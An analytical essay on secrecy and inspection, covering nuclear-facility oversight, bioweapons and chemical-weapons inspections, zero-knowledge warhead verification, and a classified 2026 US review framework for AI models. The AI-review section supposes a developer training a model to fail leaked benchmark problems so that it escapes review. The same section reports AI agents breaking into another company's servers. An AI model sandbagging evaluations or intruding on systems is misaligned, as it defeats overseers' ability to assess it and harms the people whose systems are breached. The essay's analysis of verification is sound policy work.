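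In one case, limiting contact with the Board seems to have delayed the department. In 2019 the Board recommended safety improvements at Pantex. Under the old manual, department officials would have talked to the Board's staff while drafting a plan, but this time they did not. The Board found the plan inadequate, repeated its recommendation and held a public meeting, and the department had to write another plan. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that involving the Board's staff earlier would have helped.

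Congress settled most of the argument in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. It made these changes to the Board's statute:

- The Board's mission expressly covers employees and contractors at the plants.
- The department must give "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category it has assigned to a facility.
- The secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties.
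- The Board may receive deliberative material but may not publish it if the law otherwise protects it.
- The Board and the secretary must each tell Congress twice a year about any refusals.

Congress kept only one of the order's grounds for denying access, secrecy, and applied it to individual inspectors. A manager can turn away an inspector who lacks a clearance, but the Board can then send one who has it. Similarly, the rule on deliberative material addresses the risk of publication by forbidding publication.

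In April 2020, NNSA let the Board's staff back into the Pantex discussions as silent observers on a trial basis, but reserved the right to close particular sessions. The department issued a revised order, 140.1A, that June. Dan Brouillette was by then running the department. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Urges Staff to Delve Deeper Into Nuke Sites* (2020) reports that he had written the original order as deputy secretary.

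The clause about a person's duties remained a gap, because some department lawyers suggested to GAO that it might allow refusals beyond the normal need-to-know rule. A broad enough reading would let the department decide that nobody at the Board needed a document. GAO recommended a written agreement to settle what the clause meant, and the department and the Board signed one in 2022.

### An inspectorate with one member

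The Board is supposed to have five members and needs three to take formal action. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that a retirement in January 2025 had left it with two. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October when his second term ended, leaving Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026. The 2020 act that strengthened the Board's access had made this shortage more likely. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) noted that the act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired.

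The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that after a year without a quorum the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. It could still send advice to the secretary, who would no longer have to accept or reject it publicly. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the authority to demand reports, according to ExchangeMonitor, so the Board kept one binding power. The department has often ignored these demands. It missed the January 2026 deadline for a yearly report on preventing accidental chain reactions and the April deadline for the tritium report.

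Access also got worse. In January 2026 Lee told Congress that the department had not formally refused anything in the previous six months, but had been slow to answer. Her example was the underground laboratory in Nevada, whose fire protection the Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss with NNSA. During that time, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire and life-safety requirements, even though their own experts had found the exemption technically unjustified.

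By July, Lee was calling the access problems the most serious in the Board's history. She listed eight outright refusals between January and June, several of which ended access the Board had had for years, and linked some to a March 10 memorandum from the department's leaders. The Board had been unable to review the electrical testers that Pantex uses to protect nuclear explosives from stray current. This account comes from the Board, and the secretary had not answered its April letter on the subject.

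None of the eight refusals, as Lee recorded them, mentioned clearances or leaks. NNSA said that a safety call was only for its own staff and contractors, that one set of reports was "deliberative or pre-decisional", and that two technical reviews were for internal use. It also blacked out parts of some Nevada reports because they did not concern defence nuclear facilities. NNSA also refused to provide a schedule for subcritical experiments, in which scientists test plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A secrecy claim would at least have been plausible there, because a foreign intelligence service would want that schedule, but NNSA said that the document went beyond the Board's mission.

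A leak threat model would not help counter reasons like these, because nobody has claimed that the inspectors would leak. Better access would not fill the Board's empty seats either. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and unless the president nominates and the Senate confirms new members before then, the Board may have nobody left to sign its reports to Congress.

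## Arms inspection that protects secrets

The secrecy claim is strongest against foreign inspectors, who, unlike the Board's staff, may answer to a rival government. The United States made this claim in July 2001 when it refused international inspections of its biological laboratories. Chemical weapons negotiators and nuclear physicists have looked for ways to let an inspector settle one question about a site or a weapon without learning much else.

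### The refusal of July 2001

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but sets up no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare some of their laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that his government could not support the draft, even with changes.

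*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued partly from secrecy, warning that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any country at the talks had described, so it had the most to lose. Visitors to a company might work out its market and profits from its production capacity, or learn how it arranged its equipment. The draft let a host cover sensitive items, but Mahley thought inspectors might still infer secrets from what they could see, and that a host who covered a great deal would look guilty.

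His comments about industry would make a fair start on a threat model for leaks, because they identify the information at risk and how it might leak. He was much vaguer about biodefence. He said that some provisions would harm legitimate security work, but he didn't name the provisions or the information at risk.

Mahley also argued that the inspections would not catch cheats, which would be a reason to refuse them even without secrets to protect. Thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to the treaty, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an incomplete list, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be making weapons. Chemical plants were easier to inspect because there were fewer of them and they had recognisable equipment. A cheat could get around a short list of biodefence sites by working at an unlisted one, but Mahley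 said that a complete list would make the risk to secrets "truly unbearable".

Unlike many officials who claim secrecy, Mahley weighed the risk of a leak against the benefit of inspection, and he concluded that the draft's usefulness did not outweigh its risk. But if the inspections were as useless as he said, even a tiny risk would have justified refusing them. His conclusion therefore depended more on his view that inspectors would find little than on the amount of secret information they might reveal.

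Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) answered him point by point in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. The three academics strongly favoured the protocol, but Graham Pearson had also run Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, so he knew what such a place needs to hide. They noted that the draft did not require a country to declare its vulnerabilities. They also listed 11 reports of practice visits that governments had run to see what inspectors would learn, including two at biodefence sites, in Spain and Australia. They concluded that real visits would pose minimal risk to secrets. The practice visits are useful evidence, although they don't show what a spy on the inspection team might notice.

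Their best evidence came from Mahley himself. In September 2000 he told Congress that chemical weapons inspections, at both military sites and companies, had not forced the United States to sacrifice sensitive information. He was confident that biological sites would be equally well protected before any protocol took effect. Ten months later he argued that biological secrets were unusually varied and hard to protect, but he cited no leak from a chemical inspection.

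The draft also limited how much inspectors could see. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year, each by up to four people for up to two days. Pearson and colleagues compared this with the roughly 22,000 inspections the US Food and Drug Administration makes each year. The comparison answers complaints about the burden on companies but not about leaks, because the agency's inspectors don't work for an international body.

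The three had a weaker answer to the charge that inspectors would miss cheats. They replied that the visits were meant to build confidence in countries' declarations, and that no government could be sure of hiding illegal work at a declared site. But a government could avoid that risk by doing the work at an undeclared site. The three were right that the United States had helped create this gap by persuading the other negotiators to reduce the number of biodefence sites that countries would have to declare.

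Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that no other country at the session opposed the protocol. Most were unwilling to go on without the United States, and arguments over whether to blame it kept the delegates from agreeing on a final report. A State Department official said the government's review had found 37 problems with the draft. Not all of them concerned secrecy. Mahley had also objected that some countries wanted to use the protocol to abolish existing export controls.

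Secretary of State Colin Powell said the previous administration would probably have rejected the draft too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

### The secret biodefence projects

Six weeks after Mahley's statement, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed some of what American laboratories had been doing. In a project called Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested a partial model of a Soviet germ bomb. In another, Bacchus, Pentagon experts had built a small production plant from commercially available goods to find out whether a terrorist could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs. In a third, Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to reproduce a germ that Russian scientists had reported, in order to test an American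 vaccine against it.

Administration officials told the reporters that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied this. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001), she said the draft protocol's main fault was that it would make biodefence very hard. The officials' account fits the terms of the draft, which would have required countries to disclose where they did certain kinds of defensive research. Inspectors could probably have visited the Ohio laboratory that the Pentagon had chosen for the Jefferson work.

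The officials did have information worth protecting. They argued that inspections would show adversaries the country's most serious vulnerabilities, and an enemy who knew which germs worried American scientists could concentrate on those. This is a much better reason than any in Mahley's public statement, though it would justify hiding test results more easily than hiding a laboratory's address.

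The projects also raised a legal problem. The convention lets countries keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it separately bans weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that Clear Vision was lawful because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official thought the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. Officials discussed the question again after the tests had ended but could not agree.

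At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day the story appeared, Clarke said that all the work was consistent with American treaty obligations. Alexander Gorbovsky, a Russian munitions official, disagreed. He thought that vaccine research was allowed but that developing a new strain would violate the ban. He was not an impartial judge, because Russia had inherited the remains of a huge illegal programme.

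James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the 1972 treaty, called the research, as reporters described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". He thought scientists should do such work openly, because outsiders assume the worst about a secret programme once they learn of it. At the July hearing where Mahley gave the testimony published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Leonard had also said that completing the protocol, despite its flaws, would make the country safer.

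Secrecy had kept out people much closer to the projects than foreign inspectors. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported its germ plant to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. The CIA said it had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional committees about its own work. But a former senior White House official conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking all the projects against the country's treaty commitments. An outsider with a security clearance could have done this check without revealing anything to a foreign government.

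### What managed access lets a host hide

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives foreign inspectors a right of entry but lets the host protect unrelated secrets. Its strictest form of inspection is the challenge inspection, in which a member that suspects another of a breach asks the treaty's own inspectors to examine a particular site. The rules, set out in the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, bar nationals of either country from the inspection team.

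The inspectors and the host negotiate the limits at the site itself. They have to agree how far the team may go into each place, what samples it may take and what information the host will provide. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons in several ways:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put shrouds over displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data;
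- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present;
- have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A host that covers or closes off something must still make "every reasonable effort" to show that it has nothing to do with the suspected breach. For example, the host might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must also allow as much access as its constitution permits, and it may not use these protections to conceal a breach. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method that will work, and they may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

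Suppose inspectors suspect that a building is used for chemical weapons, but it really houses missile guidance equipment. The host could shroud the equipment and lift one corner to show no tanks or pipes underneath. It could also let the team wipe a bench and test the sample for listed chemicals only. The inspectors would know that the host had something to hide, which a Glomar response (refusing to confirm or deny) is meant to conceal, but they would learn very little about the missile.

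A weakness of the system is that it gives the host time to hide evidence. The host has up to 36 hours after the inspectors enter the country to bring them to the site, and the two sides may then argue about its boundary for another 72 hours. The host must therefore let them inside within 108 hours (four and a half days), which is long enough to clean a room. To make removal harder, the rules require the host to start recording vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country, and the inspectors watch the exits once they reach the site. But they may not search people leaving or their private cars, so someone could still carry out a notebook or a small container.

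Nobody knows how well this bargaining would work against a determined cheat, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The good record that Mahley described in 2000 came from routine inspections of declared sites, where the host usually has little reason to resist.

### The box with two lights

Testing a sample only for listed chemicals tells the inspector whether they are present and keeps the rest of the sample's contents private. Doing the same for a nuclear warhead is harder, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. American and Russian treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting deployed weapons through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty on stored or dismantled warheads would need a way to show that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead.

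*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes the usual proposal, an information barrier. A closed device measures the warhead's radiation, analyses the result and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The secret measurement exists inside the device, but the inspector never sees it.

Both sides have to trust the device: the host must be sure that it doesn't secretly store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector that the host hasn't rigged it to show green whatever it measures. The device will probably stay with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it. If the inspector could take it apart after a measurement, the host would worry about what was left in its memory.

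The two sides also have to decide what makes the device show a green light. It can check for a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host then knows exactly what a fake needs to pass. It can instead compare the whole measurement with one from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. That makes cheating harder, but somebody must store a detailed secret record of a real warhead.

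### A warhead test that never records the secret

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid recording the secret at all, so they borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explained the method with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, randomly chosen number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from a bag and how many were already in the bucket. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have had a nine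 in ten chance of checking it.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a simpler design. The host fires neutrons through a warhead at an array of detectors, which would normally record an image of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host privately preloads each detector with the number that, added to the expected count, gives an agreed total.

Suppose the agreed total for each detector, or pixel, is 5,000 counts. If a true warhead adds about 1,000 counts at one pixel, the host preloads that pixel with 4,000. If the warhead adds 2,000 at another, the host preloads 3,000 there. The inspector then sees about 5,000 at every pixel, which is also what the detectors would record if there were no warhead in the way.

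Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, or 71 for a total of 5,000. If a fake contributes 1,300 counts at the first pixel, bringing the total to 5,300, the excess of 300 is about four times the normal variation. A true warhead would differ from 5,000 by that much in fewer than one in 10,000 measurements.

The random variation must not reveal the secret either. If the preload were exactly 4,000 every time, the total would vary only as much as the warhead's 1,000 counts do, by about 32. An inspector could measure that variation over many tests and work out the 1,000. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies randomly by about 63. The total then varies by √(63² + 32²) ≈ 71, however the 5,000 is divided between the preload and the warhead.

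A host who wants to pass off a fake can try to rig the preload. Since the fake adds 1,300, a preload of 3,700 would bring the total to 5,000. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random, after the host has prepared the detectors, which one to use on the suspect item and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

| Preload | Total with the true reference warhead | Total with the fake |
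|---|---|---|
| Honest: 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Rigged for the fake: 3,700 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

If the host brings one detector of each kind, the inspector has a 50% chance of pairing them the way the host hopes. Otherwise both totals are wrong. The chance of escaping detection in five independent rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%. If the host rigs both detectors, the reference warhead always gives 4,700. A preload of 3,850 would put both totals only 150 off, about twice the normal variation. That might pass once, but repeated tests would expose it.

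Cheating also endangers the host's secrets, because a total other than 5,000 reveals something about the preload. An honest host reveals nothing as long as everything works.

### What the 2016 experiment tested

The design had only been simulated on a computer until the experiment reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), which used real neutrons. The researchers used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover instead of a warhead. Their seven detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Because the bubbles can be counted from photographs, the detectors needed no electronics that someone could bug or tamper with, an advantage Princeton University (2016) also stressed.

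The matching item gave a flat result, with no more variation than chance would produce. The researchers then tried four fakes: one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added, one with a steel cube removed, and one with a steel cube replaced by aluminium. The test clearly caught the first three. The fourth was less certain, because a genuine item would give a result that unusual about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues suggested repeating the test or using a stricter standard for differences that small.

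More neutrons would also help. The experiment collected about 1,200 bubbles per detector, which gives a random variation of about 3%. Collecting 5,000 would lower it to 1.4%, but each inspection would take longer.

The researchers also calculated the odds for a larger inspection, in which a host presents one true reference warhead and nine fakes, with a preload to match each. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the reference warhead its own preload, in which case everything matches and the host escapes detection. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 19%. They thought that might be low enough to deter cheating, and further tests would reduce it.

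The experiment tested the objects from one direction, with neutrons of one energy. It showed that the comparison works, but it used no plutonium or uranium, so it did not show that the method would work on a warhead.

Confirming that the reference warhead is genuine is a harder problem. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 design in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They pointed out that the test shows only that the items are alike, so ten identical empty containers would pass. The inspector might choose a reference warhead from a deployed missile, assuming that a country wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes. But someone would have to guard that warhead between inspections and have it ready for each one.

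Marleau and colleagues also found ways an honest host could lose secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector in the example would show only its preload of 4,000, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000. If the host always placed the warhead slightly to one side, each test might pass while the combined results gradually revealed the warhead's edges. But they praised the inspector's late random choice and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detector too.

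In a later method, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host hides the warhead's contents by placing an extra piece of material, unknown to the inspector, in the neutron beam. The inspector measures the warhead and the added material together and can learn at most an upper limit on the warhead's contents. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best way to verify warheads without revealing secrets as not entirely worked out.

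### Checking AI computing without seeing the model

Rules on AI could create the same difficulty. If governments agreed to limit how much computing power anyone used to train a model, each would want to check the others' data centres. But model owners want to hide their weights, training data and code.

Most of the proposed solutions have not been put into practice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six ways to check compliance, including security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

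In one proposal, the inspector chooses what to check at random, as in the warhead test. While its chips are working, the host records a digital fingerprint of each stretch of the work, which keeps the work secret but prevents the host from changing its account later. An inspector then picks stretches at random, and a sealed computer repeats them to check that the results match. If the records of 1% of the stretches were false, an inspector who checked 300 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all (0.99^300). But both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, just as they would have to trust the box with two lights.

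The comparison also has to allow for noise, because two chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to do this in *DiFR* (2025). Their method regenerates a model's answers with the same random choices and looks for differences too large to be accidental. In their tests, it detected when someone had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. The method can check a model's answers but not its training, and the inspector needs a copy of the model.

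Cryptographers have also built true zero-knowledge proofs for AI, which don't require the checker to have the model. A 2024 system, zkLLM, could prove without revealing the model's weights that a 13-billion-parameter language model had produced a particular output. Each proof took up to 15 minutes, far longer than running the model, so proving an entire training run of a leading model this way is still impractical.

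Protected areas inside processors, called secure enclaves, are much faster. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge built a prototype that tested an openly available model inside one, without having to show the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. But that October another group showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from leading enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. An AI developer under inspection would usually have that access, since the servers would be in its own building.

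No treaty yet requires any of these checks, and they would work only on computers the inspectors knew about. Mahley similarly expected undeclared laboratories to escape the germ inspectors. A data centre would be harder to hide than a laboratory, however, because it draws a lot of power and because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips.

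## The classified AI benchmark and the unpublished US review framework

The US government reviews some AI models before their developers release them. The reviews are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order made one part of the process secret, a test of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. Officials have since refused to publish the rules of the review, and have also withheld the names of the organisations that get early access and the legal basis for the arrangement.

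### What the order says

The Federal Register published the order in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) two tasks to complete within 60 days.

The first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. The agencies would use it to measure a model's cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and a few other officials. Read literally, this gives the director power over the threshold, and the order does not separately specify who decides whether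 a particular model has crossed it. In practice, whoever controls a secret test and its pass mark also largely controls the result, so the two powers are hard to separate.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
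- help the government choose those partners, which would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order also makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These rules guard against federal reviewers leaking a company's secrets while still giving them access.

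Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used one of those powers. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the bureau gave the AI company Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. After this episode, developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

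The reviewers also have their own interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Department of War is thus a customer for the models it helps to review. It therefore has reason to want them to be reliable, and perhaps also to be lenient with a supplier it needs.

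### The case for a secret test

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 problems and that the review covers any model that solves at least 60. A developer has a model that can solve 70% of such problems. If the developer obtains 30 of the benchmark problems and trains the model to fail them, the model will solve only 49 (70% of the other 70) and escape the review.

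A leak can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the same 30 problems and their solutions end up in the training data of a model that can solve only half of such problems, it will solve all 30 and half of the other 70, scoring 65 instead of 50.

Some of the benchmark's problems may be harmful in themselves. A realistic hacking test might include an unpatched software flaw or a technique the NSA uses against foreign networks. An official could write a threat model for a leak of either in a few lines.

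The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. Disclosing it would show a foreign government how capable a model must be before it worries the NSA. A developer who knew the threshold could aim just below it, but would also need a good copy of the test to know where its model stood. The order already lets developers ask whether a model is covered, so a company that asked about several models could work out roughly where the threshold is.

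Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to spot. Benchmarks sometimes contain broken problems or measure the wrong skill, and the outside researchers who would normally notice such flaws can't examine this one. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it names no outside reviewer for the benchmark. A cleared panel like the one that examined Skipjack could check the problems and publish its verdict, as long as it could repeat the check whenever the NSA changed them.

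### A finished framework that nobody published

In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that basic questions remained open, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. The official would not describe it and said that things being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

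Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with invited companies.

Some of the framework's contents leaked to the news site Axios, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises the Axios reports. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models, whose developers keep their inner workings private, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It does not clearly define either criterion. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, officials from several parts of the administration examine the model in a high-security environment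 that logs who uses it, and the company's own employees have restricted access.

The reasons for hiding test problems do not fully apply to the rest of the framework. Only some details of its procedures are sensitive. The government has access to a powerful unreleased model for up to 30 days, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know where that happens and who can log in. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials could withhold the location and the list of people with access and still publish how long a review lasts, what a developer must submit and whether the developer can contest the result.

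The risk of leaks gives officials almost no reason to keep the legal authority secret, because an adversary gains nothing from learning which statute an American official relies on. Lawyers may need privacy to give frank advice, but that is a separate reason, and officials can keep the advice private and still name the statute.

The names of the trusted partners are the hardest case. If the government listed the banks, hospitals and utilities with early access to a model that is good at hacking, a thief would know where to steal it. But the public could also use the list to check whether officials had favoured friendly companies, and Protect Democracy says the public has no way to check this. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and let congressional auditors read the names.

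The company previews are good evidence that officials did not consider the draft too dangerous to leave the government, so refusing to show it to a congressional committee would be hard to justify as a precaution against leaks. They are weaker evidence for publication, because publishing the draft would make it available to foreign governments, and a company that has promised confidentiality might keep it from them.

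### Positions on the secrecy

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*. That is a fair defence of the benchmark's secrecy, but it hardly applies to the pages that the official said in August were unclassified.

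Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on September 9 that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. The White House had largely left open-source developers out of its previews, which gave the big companies a head start. If the framework does exclude open models, their developers have less to comply with, but they still need to know where the boundary lies before they decide how to release a model. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a broader criticism, accusing Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe" from AI.

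In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. His title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, which implies that it isn't voluntary, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is. If companies can refuse without consequences, the framework is closer to a request than a law, and the president needs little legal authority to issue it. If they can't, the government is applying secret rules to private businesses, and the final clause of the order's section on reviews means much less than it appears to.

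The companies appear to have preferred cooperation to a fight. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to vetted partners, although there was no public order to do so. This cooperation does not show what the companies think of the secrecy, and those that were included had the least to lose from it.

### The suit and the September agreement

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It requested the texts of the review framework and of the terms for GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that the same executive order created to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It also asked which companies took part in each and under what legal authority. The group explicitly said it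 was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the export bureau did not answer within the ten days the law allows when Protect Democracy asked for faster handling. The science office said the group had sent its request by the wrong route. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have forced the agencies to act before the case was over.

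The group justified the hurry by arguing that the records would soon be out of date. New models were passing through the review every few weeks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire on September 30, and an administration official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress would therefore have to vote on protecting a programme whose terms it had not seen. The group also contrasted the government's silence with the response to a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks.

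The draft order that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court set a deadline of September 15 for the agencies to finish their searches. They would then have had until September 30 to hand over the records and a Vaughn index of anything they withheld. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a joint report to the court on September 15 that narrowed the request to four things:

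- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE;
- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

The agreement did not make the framework public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's essay of October 13 began from the same fact.

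### Thirty records and sixty pages

On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, which takes its name from a 1973 case in which an appeals court refused to let the government withhold a mass of documents on a general assertion. Bot Mutiny's account of the entries can be set out like this:

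| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

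Even from this short list, outsiders learned that the government was approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework, and that it sent an average of one message every three days. According to the index, officials drew the partners from customer lists the companies had submitted. So the companies seem to have proposed their own customers, and the government decided which could go first. A reply that neither confirmed nor denied having records would have hidden all of this. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

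Exemption 1 covers information that an executive order requires to stay secret for national defence or foreign policy, if officials have properly classified it. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is plausible for the partner messages because the names would show a thief where to look.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government cited the 2015 cybersecurity act, which shields threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A customer list does not obviously fit either category, and a framework that the government wrote itself seems an even weaker fit. Officials could argue that the review is a defensive measure because it is a procedure for reducing cyber threats, but a court would have to read the statute broadly to accept that.

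Agencies often claim the first and third exemptions together. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which the judge could decide both claims by asking whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A single question is less useful here because the cybersecurity act and the classification order protect different kinds of information, so a document could be properly classified and still fall outside the act.

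Exemption 4 protects confidential business information obtained from outside the government. Customer lists are a standard example, and the exemption is probably the government's strongest ground for withholding the partners' names. It does not concern foreign espionage, and it does not cover anything in those 46 pages that officials wrote themselves, such as the conditions they attached to early access, unless the conditions would reveal the customers.

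Exemption 5 protects communications within the government that would be privileged in a lawsuit. ONCD relied on three of these privileges, which cover presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' advice to clients. These privileges fit the draft executive order well, since it dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But that draft is the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the two programmes. That leaves readers with only the signed order to show which law the government relies on, and it cites just the Constitution and "the laws of the United States".

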